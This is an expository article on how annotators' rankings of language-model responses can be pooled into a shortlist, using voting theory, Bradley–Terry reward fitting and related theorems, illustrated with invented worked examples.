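# Pooling annotators' rankings of model responses into a shortlist

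## The task of turning many rankings into a shortlist

A large language model can answer one prompt in many ways. It gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt soon diverge. A setting called the temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely word. Developers who want several answers to choose from run the model repeatedly at a temperature above zero. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common settings for one such use are temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 and 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

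Software can't judge which of two short poems about a goldfish is better the way it can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, so developers ask people, called annotators, to rank a model's responses to prompts like that. People also find it much easier to tell a good response from a bad one than to write a good one. But annotators who rank the same responses seldom agree, so someone has to combine their rankings into a shortlist, a small set of responses to keep. Most of the theory for doing this comes from the study of elections, with voters in place of annotators and candidates in place of responses.

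Developers use such judgments mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. First, they train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The standard assumption behind the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives the chance that a person prefers response a to response b as exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), where r is the score. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when a scores one point higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that follows the initial training on text and also includes methods that reward a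 model for answers a program can verify.

A developer may want to keep a few responses for several reasons, including further training. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as widely used and poorly documented, developers generate many responses, score them, and train the model on the top ones. They may keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses across all prompts. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, the second method keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. A reward model normally scores the responses, but a panel of annotators could do it instead.

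Another reason to make a shortlist is that expert review is limited. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) takes its problem from EteRNA, an online game whose players design RNA molecules. Players propose thousands of designs a week, but a laboratory can make only a few, so the players vote on which ones to make and the laboratory then tests those to find the best. Specialists who check a model's medical or legal answers can likewise review only a few of them. A developer may also want to show users more than one answer. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that a voting rule with several winners could pick a handful of answers, which the system would list as bullet points to give the user an overview.

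### Thirteen annotators and five responses

In an invented example, thirteen annotators rank five responses to one prompt, and the developer will keep two. Responses A and B are concise and nearly identical. D is detailed, E is cautious, and C is a compromise between the styles.

| Annotators | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | A B C D E |
| 4 | D C E B A |
| 2 | E C D B A |

Each row shows a *ranking*, a complete order of the responses without ties. All thirteen rankings together form the *profile*. The table gives only the number of annotators behind each ranking, which is enough to apply any rule that treats annotators alike (anonymity). A *shortlist* of size two is any pair of responses, and there are ten such pairs.

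One way to read the profile is to compare the responses in pairs. A response wins a *pairwise majority* over another if more than half the annotators, here at least seven, rank it higher. A beats each of the others by 7 to 6. B beats C, D and E by the same margin. C beats D by 9 to 4 and E by 11 to 2, and D beats E by 11 to 2. A is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it wins all its pairwise contests.

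Another way is to count points. A response's *Borda score* is one point for every response ranked below it, summed over the annotators.

| Response | From the 7 | From the 4 | From the 2 | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (concise) | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| B (concise) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| C (compromise) | 14 | 12 | 6 | 32 |
| D (detailed) | 7 | 16 | 4 | 27 |
| E (cautious) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

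C wins although no annotator ranks it first. None ranks it below third, while six of the thirteen rank A last. The two measures are named after Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* recounts their argument over cases like this one, which began in the 18th century.

The example is simpler than most annotation work. Dai and Fleisig point out that in RLHF, each annotator sees only a small subset of the responses, different annotators see different subsets, and the developer wants a score that also works for responses nobody has judged. In an election, the list of candidates is fixed and every voter can rank all of them. Results about elections therefore apply most directly when the same people rank the same few responses in full, as the thirteen do.

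### Three aims

Which two responses should the developer keep? That depends on what the shortlist is for, and three different aims lead to different rules.

If the developer wants the best few responses, one option is a test due to William Gehrlein, which requires that a majority prefer every response on the list to every response off it. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) discusses this test. Only A and B pass, since each beats C, D and E, but they are also the two responses that the other six annotators like least. The paper shows the same effect in a larger example. If 501 voters rank twenty candidates in one order and 499 rank them in the reverse order, the only list of ten that passes is the first group's top ten, so the 499 voters have no influence on the result. Borda scores instead select C and A, so a developer who wants the best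 few still has to decide what "best" means.

The developer may instead want a list that includes something for every sizeable group. Aziz and colleagues propose *local stability* as the criterion. A shortlist is locally stable unless too many annotators prefer the same omitted response to everything on it. Aziz and colleagues set the limit at n/(k+1) annotators, where n is the number of annotators and k is the length of the list. In the example, the limit is 13/3, so five annotators are enough to make a list unstable. The pair A and B fails because six annotators prefer C to both. A passes with C, D or E, and no other pair passes. Under a laxer limit of n/k, rounded up, it would take seven annotators to make a list unstable, so A and B would also pass. Someone has to choose the limit, because the mathematics doesn't determine how large a group must be to count.

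"Every group finds something" is also ambiguous, because it can mean serving groups in proportion to their size or reaching as many people as possible. Lackner (2017), in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, illustrates the difference with three places to fill and 100 voters who approve candidates instead of ranking them. Sixty-six approve of a, b and c, thirty-three approve of d only, and one approves of e only. Choosing the candidates with the most approvals gives a, b and c. Serving groups in proportion to their size gives two of those three plus d. Reaching the most voters gives one of the three plus d and e, so one voter gets as many places as the sixty-six.

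(The voting literature often uses "shortlisting" for the best few alone, as when a committee draws up candidates for an academic post. Lackner and Maly (2020), in *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, impose an efficiency requirement on shortlists that proportional representation cannot meet. Here the word covers all three aims.)

The third aim assumes that the responses have a correct order and that each ranking is a noisy version of it. Procaccia and colleagues use a model in which an annotator judges each pair of responses correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and starts over if her judgments form a cycle. The task is then statistical, and they distinguish three versions: find the k responses most likely to include the single best one, the k most likely to be the true top k, or the k most likely to be the true top k in the right order. EteRNA needs only the first, because laboratory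 tests will identify a great design once it has been made.

All three versions are provably computationally hard in general. When the judgments are very noisy, though, the k responses with the highest Borda scores are the best choice for the first two versions. With five responses, one can also calculate the answer directly by going through all 120 possible true orders. For the first version, the best pair given the thirteen rankings depends on how reliable one takes the annotators to be. It is A and B if p is above roughly 0.64, and A and C if p is lower.

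### Error and disagreement

Whether that third aim makes sense depends on why annotators differ. Adding annotators helps if they differ by mistake, because independent errors tend to cancel, but if they want different things, it only lets us estimate more exactly how many people are in each camp. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume people's preferences reflect one true reward function, apart from noise.

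The running example fits that assumption badly. If the order given by the seven is the truth, the four who prefer D have eight of the ten pairs the wrong way round, and the two who prefer E have nine. Careless annotators would scatter their mistakes. Here seven people agree on every pair and the other six reverse nearly the whole order, which looks much more like two camps with different tastes.

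There is evidence of such camps among people who judge real systems. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, describes the experts' disagreement as "framework-based and normative" because they applied different professional standards. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the further problem that when a prompt has several acceptable responses, it is unclear what a pooled preference measures.

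Still, annotators can differ consistently without differing in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort annotators' answers into four kinds: answers from people who have no opinion but have to respond, preferences that people form on the spot and would form differently tomorrow, products of the questionnaire, and real preferences. Their example of a questionnaire effect is the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If the four who prefer D read "helpful" as "thorough", a clearer instruction would fix the problem, but changing the voting rule would not. Asking people the same question twice exposes missing opinions but not this problem, because an annotator with her own reading of the word will apply it consistently.

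Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much inconsistent annotators affect the results in two existing datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators gave ratings, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to rankings, but it suggests that a developer should check the quality of the rankings before debating which pooling rule to use. They also accept that when people share an understanding of the task and hold settled views, their differences are mostly random error and pooling recovers the signal. Those conditions plausibly hold when one response is clearly better.

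### The first of two stages

When a shortlist goes to experts or users, they make the final choice instead of the annotators. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2010) documents the use of this old arrangement to fill offices in many countries. A committee votes on a list of k names, and one person from outside the committee picks from it.

*Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) sets out a general framework for such procedures. *Shortlisters* apply one rule to the full pool, and *agents* then apply another rule to whatever is left. The paper proposes a research programme and gives definitions and small examples, but no theorems or data. Its main claim is that a good shortlist is different from a good set of winners. In one example, four agents each have a different favourite project but share the same second choice. The shortlist has room for four projects, two of which will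 be funded. A standard fairness condition puts the four favourites on the shortlist if it is applied as if the shortlist were the final result. This excludes the shared second choice, which the same condition requires when it is applied to the final pair.

Elkind and colleagues therefore propose to judge a shortlist by the final decision made from it. Their requirement, which they call *recovery*, is that this decision should have the desired property when checked against the agents' preferences over the whole pool. Suppose the thirteen annotators are the agents, they will choose one response by majority, and the desired property is that the Condorcet winner wins. Then any pair that contains A meets the requirement, whichever response takes the second place. Another example in the paper gives a reason to give that place to a response the minority prefers. If half the agents approve of one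 project and 30% of another, leaving the less popular one off the shortlist doesn't change the outcome, but its supporters may feel manipulated and stay away next time.

If someone else makes the final choice, the second place on the shortlist also affects the outcome. An expert who shares the ranking D C E B A gets only her fourth choice from a shortlist of A and B. From A and C she gets her second choice, and from A and D her first. A developer who doesn't know what the expert or the user will want therefore has a practical reason to avoid near-copies, besides fairness to annotators. A longer list would also help, but whoever chooses would have more to read.

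In the paper's example from RLHF, the language model is the shortlister, since it narrows all possible outputs to the few that annotators see. When annotators draw up a shortlist for experts or users, they do the narrowing themselves. If the developer trains on every shortlisted response, there is no later stage. Elkind and colleagues place this case at one end of their scale, where the shortlist is as long as the list of winners and the shortlisters decide for everyone. With A and B on the list, the model would then learn the concise style from two nearly identical examples, and nobody could later choose D instead.

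## Theorems on which responses a rule selects

Eight standard rules, applied to the rankings of the thirteen annotators, keep three different pairs.

| Rule | What it does | Pair kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked pairs | accepts majority verdicts, most lopsided first | A and B |
| Kemeny | finds the order that contradicts the fewest judgments | A and B |
| Copeland | counts majority contests won | A and B |
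| Bloc | counts places in the top two | A and B |
| Borda | counts responses ranked lower | C and A |
| Single non-transferable vote | counts first places | A and D |
| Single transferable vote | counts first places, then passes votes on | A and D |
| Chamberlin–Courant | counts points for each annotator's favourite on the list | A and D |

All eight come from the study of elections. The theorems below on fitting a Bradley–Terry model come from work on RLHF itself.

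### How the rules reach their pairs

Ranked pairs goes through the majority verdicts from most to least lopsided, accepting each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Here it accepts C over E and D over E (both 11 to 2), then C over D (9 to 4), then the seven 7-to-6 verdicts. None of them conflict, so the final order is A B C D E and the top two are A and B. Copeland, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, gives the same order because A wins four, B three, C two, D one and E none.

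Kemeny's rule uses all 130 pairwise judgments, ten from each annotator, and selects the order that contradicts the fewest. That order is A B C D E, which contradicts 50. Moving C to the top contradicts 52. If annotators make independent errors of the kind Procaccia and colleagues assume, each contradicted judgment multiplies the probability of the data by (1 − p)/p, so the order with the fewest contradictions is the most likely true order. Kemeny's rule therefore suits the aim of recovering a correct order, but its top two responses aren't necessarily the pair most likely to contain the best response. For unreliable annotators, that pair was A and C.

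*Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) defines the rules in the rest of the table. Bloc gives a response one point for each annotator who ranks it in their top k, where k is two here. A and B get seven points each, C six, D four and E two, so Bloc selects A and B. If just one of the seven annotators who rank B second moved C up to second place, the pair would be A and C.

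Ranked pairs, Copeland and Bloc are all suitable for keeping the best few responses, if "best" means what the majority prefers. Borda is also suitable, but it favors responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable. The pair Borda selects here is also locally stable, though the rule doesn't guarantee this.

The three rules that keep D are better suited to representing each sizeable group of annotators. Single non-transferable vote counts only first places (seven for A, four for D, two for E), so C gets nothing for its six second places.

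Single transferable vote uses more of each ranking. With thirteen annotators and two places, its quota is five votes. A has seven first places, so it takes one place and uses up five of those rankings. The other two now count for B. D then has four votes, B and E have two each, and C has none. None of these reaches five, so the rule eliminates C and then either B or E, which are tied. Either way, D gains two votes and takes the second place with six.

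Chamberlin–Courant gives each annotator one representative, her favourite response on the list, and adds up the Borda points that annotators give their representatives. A and D score 48 out of a possible 52, because the seven and the four get their first choices and the last two get their third. A and C score 46, and A and B only 34. Monroe's rule also requires each response to represent about the same number of annotators. It picks A and D too, with A representing seven annotators and D six. Another version scores a list only by how well the worst-off annotator does. It picks C with either A or B, because every annotator then gets at least her second choice.

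Chamberlin–Courant can drop a response when the shortlist gets longer. If the developer keeps only one response, the rule picks C, the Borda winner. If the developer keeps two, it picks A and D, and if three, A, D and E. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues want every response on a list of k to stay on the list of k + 1 when the aim is to list the best responses. This requirement matters less for a list meant to cover different tastes, because the best compromise is redundant once each group has its own favourite on the list.

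The rule is also hard to compute for large pools, so people use a shortcut that repeatedly adds whichever response raises the total most. The shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. On this profile it picks C and then A. This list differs from the optimal one and scores 46 points, which is 96% of the optimum.

### When majorities form a cycle

The running example has a Condorcet winner, but many profiles don't, even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose four annotators rank three responses A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so whichever response the developer picks, a majority prefers another one.

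Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by dropping its weakest majority. It accepts B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A because the first two results already put A above C. The order is A B C, so a shortlist of two keeps A and B. Kemeny gives the same order, because A B C contradicts ten judgments and the next best order, B C A, contradicts twelve. Copeland ties all three, since each response wins one contest. Borda gives A and B ten points each and C seven, so it also shortlists A and B but ties them for first.

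A developer can also leave the cycle unbroken and draw a response at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe *maximal lotteries*, which set the probabilities so that no other response or lottery over responses beats the chosen lottery on average. For the nine annotators, the lottery picks A five times in nine, C three times and B once. B gets the smallest share because it beats only C and loses 6 to 3 to A, the most likely draw. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to the whole language model by training it against other versions of itself.

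If Borda ranks the same response first for two separate panels of annotators, it also ranks that response first when the panels merge. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, list this property among those that matter for comparing AI systems. They cite a 1978 theorem that no rule without randomness can both have this property and always select the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries have both properties, but developers who need a fixed list may not want a random one.

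### What fitting a Bradley–Terry model selects

Most developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to annotators' comparisons and keep the highest-scoring responses, without explicitly choosing a voting rule. Under ideal conditions, this is equivalent to using the Borda rule.

The conditions are strict. There is one prompt. The developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair, and every pair counts equally in the fit. Each response has its own score, which can be set without changing any other response's score. Finally, a best fit with finite scores must exist.

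Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the model's chance that a response wins when its score is x points higher. Fitting means choosing scores r that make the observed preferences as likely as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum over all ordered pairs of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, and that gives

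Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where both sums run over every response z other than y. The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left side is the number of contests the model expects y to win. Now count a contest between y and itself as a tie and add one half to both sides. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(x) is the sum of σ(x − r(z)) over all responses. This f is the same function for every response, and it rises with x. A response with more Borda points therefore has a higher score, which is what the theorem claims.

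Fitting the model to the thirteen annotators gives C a score of about 0.39, A 0.13, B and D 0.07 each, and E −0.65. Borda gives the same order, including the tie between B and D. The model gives C a 56% chance of beating A, although seven of the thirteen annotators prefer A. One score per response can't reproduce every pairwise result, so the fit matches each response's average win rate.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on rating players in tournaments. They also show that, in the ideal case, later training multiplies the language model's original probability of each response by an amount that grows with the response's score. The responses with the most Borda points therefore gain the most.

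Real data meet few of these conditions, so the theorem is best read as a description of what the method aims at.

A common way of cleaning the data changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace annotators' separate judgments of a pair with the majority's verdict before fitting. P(y, z) is then 1 if the majority prefers y and 0 if it doesn't, so the right side of the equation counts the contests y wins, which is its Copeland score. For the thirteen annotators, this changes the shortlist from C and A to A and B, because C's 11 to 2 win over E now counts the same as A's 7 to 6 win over C.

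(Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this example after the cleaning. The majority verdicts agree perfectly with the order A B C D E, so the fit can always improve by stretching the gaps between scores, and no finite scores are best. The order comes out the same. In practice a penalty on large scores or an early stop keeps the numbers finite.)

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses meant to make a fit follow Copeland's or Kemeny's rule. Their Kemeny loss adds roughly the same amount for every contradicted judgment, however large the gap in scores, so it is a smooth count of contradictions. The Copeland version is less convincing. They prove that it gets the majority's direction right for any single pair, but they note that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does too. Summed over many pairs, with only a small penalty on large scores, their Copeland loss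 also adds about the same amount for each contradiction, so it should tend towards Kemeny's order.

### Near-copies

The model happened to produce a second concise response, B, that is almost the same as A, and its presence affects who takes second place under Borda. Without B, C has 26 points, while A and D tie at 21. Adding B gives A seven more points, one from each annotator who ranks it above B, and gives D six, so A leads D by 28 to 27.

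Adding a slightly worse copy of a response can have an even larger effect. Suppose the pool of five gains a copy of D that every annotator ranks just below D. D gains thirteen points, C gains nine and A gains seven. C now has 41 points, D has 40 and A has 35, so the shortlist is C and D. If a second such copy is added, D comes first.

Language models produce some answers more often than others, so a sample of responses will often contain several versions of one answer, which can distort a Bradley–Terry fit. Lanctot and colleagues show this with Elo ratings, which rest on the same statistical model. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the ratings give A only a 63% chance of beating C. Nearly all the comparisons involve a copy of B, so the ratings fit those comparisons well and the one between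 A and C poorly.

Copies have the opposite effect on first-place counts, because they split the vote. If three of the seven annotators preferred B to A, A would have four first places and only tie with D.

Lanctot and colleagues list ranked pairs and maximal lotteries among the rules under which adding copies of a response can't upset the result, and Borda, Copeland and Kemeny among those under which it can. This resistance to copies protects the top place but doesn't guarantee a varied list. For example, ranked pairs keeps A and B from the full pool, but A and C if B is missing. Whether that's a fault depends on the aim. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues say that a list of the best should usually include both of two similar candidates or neither, while an airline choosing films for a flight should take at most one.

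Procaccia and co-authors propose a repair for Bradley–Terry fitting, described by Halpern and colleagues, that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Near-copies therefore split one weight between them. If A and B each count half in the running example, A's lead over D shrinks from one point to a quarter of a point. They prove that adding a close enough copy changes the other scores by an arbitrarily small amount, provided that the fit mildly penalizes large scores and similar responses get similar judgments. However, someone has to choose how to measure closeness. If the measure treats a correct dosage and a wrong one as near-copies because the sentences differ by a digit, the two responses will split one weight, even though annotators especially need to tell them apart.

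### Scores that depend on features

So far each response has had its own score. A reward model can't store a separate score for each response, because it has to score responses that nobody has judged. It computes scores from features of the text, so a change to the model that raises one response's score changes others too.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of known features and only the weights are fitted. They look for Pareto optimality, which requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Borda has this property, and so does Bradley–Terry fitting when each response's score can be set freely. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality,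 and so can any method that minimises a loss of the same general shape.

In an invented example, four responses have 100, 200, 1,100 and 1,100 words, and clarity ratings of 50, 50, 100 and 101. Eight of ten annotators prefer longer responses and two prefer shorter ones. All ten prefer the clearer of two equally long responses. The best Bradley–Terry fit adds about 0.50 points to a response's score for every 100 words and subtracts about 0.07 for every point of clarity. If the shortest response scores zero, the clearer long response scores 1.64 and the less clear one 1.71, even though all ten annotators prefer the clearer one.

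The problem is the weight on length. Most annotators prefer 200 words to 100, which pulls that weight up. But at 0.50 per 100 words, length alone would put the long responses five points ahead of the shortest one and give them a 99% chance of winning, while only 80% of annotators prefer them. Clarity is the only other feature that distinguishes the long responses, so the fit lowers their scores through the weight on clarity. The unanimous comparison pulls that weight the other way, but its two responses differ by only one point of clarity, so it has little influence.

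Ge and colleagues prove that any rule will sometimes violate a unanimous preference if it uses only the winner of each majority contest and must produce an order that some weighted sum could give. Their own rule allows only orders that some weighted sum could give and that don't contradict a unanimous preference. Among the responses ranked first in at least one of these orders, it gives first place to the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place the same way, and so on.

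Two things limit how much this matters. First, annotators who disagree are rarely unanimous. Halpern and colleagues concede this, but add that every standard voting rule does better than a method that can ignore unanimous agreement. Second, real reward models usually learn their features along with the weights. However, Halpern and colleagues cite later work that finds the same failure in richer kinds of model, so flexibility alone doesn't remove it. An and colleagues' comparison of methods credits Bradley–Terry with Pareto optimality, which is correct only when each response's score can be set freely. A developer who only wants to shortlist responses that annotators have already ranked can avoid the problem by applying a voting rule directly to the rankings.

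### Lists that no majority rejects

Majority preferences can form cycles, so every response may lose to some other response by a majority. A *Condorcet winning set* extends the idea of an unbeaten response to a short list. For each omitted response, fewer than half of the annotators prefer it to everything on the list. This is local stability with a limit of n/2 instead of n/(k + 1).

Any two of the three responses in the nine-annotator cycle form such a set. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme cycle with six voters and six candidates. Each candidate loses to another by five votes to one, yet two candidates from opposite sides of the cycle form such a set.

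Two responses aren't always enough. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine, who introduced the idea, combined two cycles to build an election that needs three. They also gave a simple argument for an upper limit. Some response must win or draw its majority contests against at least half of the others. Adding that response to the shortlist, discarding those it beats or draws with, and repeating the process gives a list of about ten for 1,000 responses. The list grows slowly with the pool, and for years it wasn't clear whether this growth was necessary.

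Work from 2020 implied that every election has a Condorcet winning set of at most 32 candidates, regardless of the number of voters and candidates. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues lowered the bound to six, and Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, lowered it to five. Nobody has found an election that needs more than three. According to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026), it was still open in February 2026 whether the lowest possible bound is three, four or five.

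*An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) proves the result for five by drawing the list at random from a well-chosen lottery and showing that some draw must work. For a fixed number t between 0 and 1, a response is "high" for an annotator if she prefers it to a random draw from the lottery with probability greater than t.

First, there is a lottery under which every response is high for at most a share 1 − t of the annotators. A response drawn from any lottery is high for a given annotator with probability at most 1 − t, because only the top 1 − t of the lottery can be above her threshold. A fixed-point theorem gives a lottery that draws only responses that are high for as many annotators as possible. Since those responses are high for at most 1 − t of the annotators on average, no response can exceed that share.

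Next, we draw k responses independently from this lottery. An annotator is covered if the list contains a response such that every response she likes better is high for her. Each draw covers her with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws fail to cover her with probability at most t^k. Some list of k responses must therefore leave at most a share t^k of the annotators uncovered.

An annotator who prefers an omitted response to the whole list is either covered or not. If she is covered, she ranks the response high, which at most a fraction 1 − t of annotators do. If she isn't, she is among the remaining t^k. So at most 1 − t + t^k of annotators prefer any given omitted response to the whole list. With k = 5 and t about 0.67, this bound is 46.5%, which is less than half. With k = 4 the lowest bound the formula can give is 52.8%, so this argument only works for k of at least 5.

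The same formula implies that there is always a shortlist of two for which at most 75% of annotators prefer any single omitted response to both members. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues describe elections in which every pair omits a response that at least two thirds of voters prefer to both members, so no rule can guarantee a figure below two thirds.

The proof shows that a good list exists but doesn't identify it. For small pools, a program can find one by checking every list, since twenty responses have only 15,504 lists of five. The results also assume rankings without ties, but annotators who can't tell two responses apart will want to report ties. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* leaves limits for ordinary elections with ties as a question for future work.

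A limit of half is easy to meet, though, because any list that contains the Condorcet winner passes, including A and B, which fail the stricter limit. The next section covers proportional requirements for groups, which are more demanding.

The definition also counts only one good response per annotator. That's reasonable if a user will pick only one answer, but less so if the developer trains on the whole list. Song and colleagues therefore compare an omitted response with each annotator's t-th favourite on the list, where t is now a whole number. For the second favourite, with the limit still at one half, they prove that nineteen responses always suffice and that fewer than five sometimes don't, though even five is long for a shortlist.

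### Lists that set their own length

For all these rules, someone has to fix the length of the list. If the third and fourth responses are almost level, a fixed length of three includes one and excludes the other for no good reason. In *Approval-Based Shortlisting*, Lackner and Maly study rules that also determine the length. These rules use approvals instead of rankings, so annotators' rankings have to be converted first, for example by counting each annotator's top two responses as approved.

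Four axioms constrain a shortlisting rule based on approvals. The rule must treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. If two candidates have equally many approvals, it must include both or neither. Under the fourth axiom, *efficiency*, it can't include a candidate while leaving out another with more approvals. A rule that satisfies all four can only rank candidates by approvals and choose where to cut off the list.

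Their example has ten voters and eight candidates with 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals. A *threshold* rule keeps every candidate above a fixed share of the voters, and a threshold of one half keeps the first five. *Largest gap* cuts at the biggest drop in approvals. Two drops of three tie for biggest, and the rule uses the earlier one, so it also keeps five. *First k-gap* cuts at the first drop of at least k. With k = 2 it keeps four, since the first such drop is from 8 to 6.

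If each of the thirteen annotators' top two responses count as approved, A and B have seven approvals each, C has six, D four and E two. A threshold of one half keeps A and B, while largest gap and first 2-gap both keep A, B and C. If the top three count as approved, C has thirteen approvals, A and B have seven each, and D and E have six each. The threshold then keeps A, B and C, while both gap rules keep only C. The method of converting rankings to approvals can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule, and the theorems do not cover how to choose that method.

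Lackner and Maly prove that threshold rules are the only rules under which whether a response makes the list depends only on its own approvals. If the list must never be empty and must never separate two responses whose approvals differ by less than k, first k-gap always gives the shortest list allowed. Under threshold rules, first k-gap and largest gap, adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change which existing responses are selected, and the copy is selected if and only if the original is. Rules that aim for a preferred length lack this property because the copy takes up a place.

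Unlike the other two rules, largest gap has the weakness that removing a losing candidate can change the shortlist. With approvals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it keeps only the first candidate. Without the third candidate, the biggest drop is from 2 to 0, so it keeps the second candidate too.

First k-gap has a different problem. If no drop is large enough, it keeps every response, even one that nobody approves. Lackner and Maly show that a rule can always include responses that everyone approves, exclude those that no one approves, and respect gaps of size k only if there are more than (k − 1)(m − 1) annotators, where m is the number of responses. With thirteen annotators and five responses, k can be at most 4, and a gap that small may be due to chance. For 100 annotators, they calculate that k must be at least 12 to keep the chance of separating two equally good responses below 10%, assuming that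 annotators judge independently.

Because these rules are all efficient, none of them can produce a proportional list. Counting top-two places as approvals, D has four approvals and C has six, so any efficient list that includes D must also include A, B and C. The rules therefore cannot select the pair A and D, which the single transferable vote and Chamberlin–Courant both choose.

Lackner and Maly accept this because they want to be fair to candidates, so that the most deserving ones make the list. Their statistical argument is that if approvals are noisy signs of quality, then under reasonable assumptions the candidates with the most approvals are the most likely to be the best. That's a good reason to adopt the axiom when annotators differ because of mistakes, but with two camps like those among the thirteen, efficiency means that the larger camp's candidates fill the list first.

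## Theorems on equal treatment of annotators and responses

A rule that pools rankings should presumably favour no annotator and no response. Voting theorists call the first condition anonymity and the second neutrality. Most of the theorems about them come from the study of elections, but two of the papers below, one on groups of annotators and one on sequences of prompts, start from language models.

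A rule f takes a profile P and gives a result f(P). The rule is *anonymous* if f(P) stays the same when annotators swap rankings, so the result can depend only on how many annotators gave each ranking. The rule is *neutral* if f(σ(P)) = σ(f(P)) for every renaming σ of the responses. For example, if A and D trade names in all thirteen rankings, they must also trade names in the result. A rule that favours whichever response the model generated first is not neutral.

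A pooling rule is anonymous if its result depends only on how many annotators gave each ranking, whether or not their names are hidden. A company can publish all thirteen annotators' names beside their rankings and still use an anonymous rule, as long as it counts everyone once. If it removes the names but counts annotator 0412 twice, the rule is not anonymous. Because an anonymous rule uses only the counts, the company can delete identities before pooling. A rule with weights requires some information about who gave each ranking.

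### When a tie is unavoidable

Suppose one annotator prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and the rule has to name one winner. Say it names A. If the two responses swap names, neutrality requires the winner to become B. But there is still one annotator who prefers A and one who prefers B, so anonymity requires the winner to remain A, and no rule can satisfy both requirements. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof and describes the result as folklore.

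If renaming the responses leaves the counts unchanged, an anonymous and neutral rule must give a result that the renaming also leaves unchanged. For example, if three annotators rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and three rank C > A > B, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same counts but moves every response, so the rule cannot choose a single winner. In the previous section's cycle, the nine annotators were split four, three and two. No renaming preserves those counts, so an anonymous and neutral rule could choose A.

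Whether such a symmetric profile exists depends only on the number of annotators and the number of responses. The economist Hervé Moulin found the condition, which has two versions. In the version Xia cites, an anonymous and neutral rule that always names one winner is impossible exactly when the number of responses can be written as a sum of divisors of the number of annotators, excluding the divisor 1. This version doesn't require the rule to respect unanimous preferences.

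Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, cite the version that does. They also require that the rule never select a response if every annotator prefers the same other response to it. They call this condition efficiency, but it differs from Lackner and Maly's axiom of the same name. Such a rule exists exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1, where n is the number of annotators and m the number of responses. In other words, no whole number from 2 to m divides n.

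The two versions differ for three annotators and four responses. Four isn't a sum of threes, so a rule exists under the first version, but 3 and 4! share the factor 3, so none exists under the second. Suppose the three annotators rank A, B and C in a cycle and all put D last. D is the only response that the cycle's symmetry leaves in place, so an anonymous and neutral rule has to select it even though all three annotators rank it last. A developer would not accept that result, so the second version is the one to use in practice.

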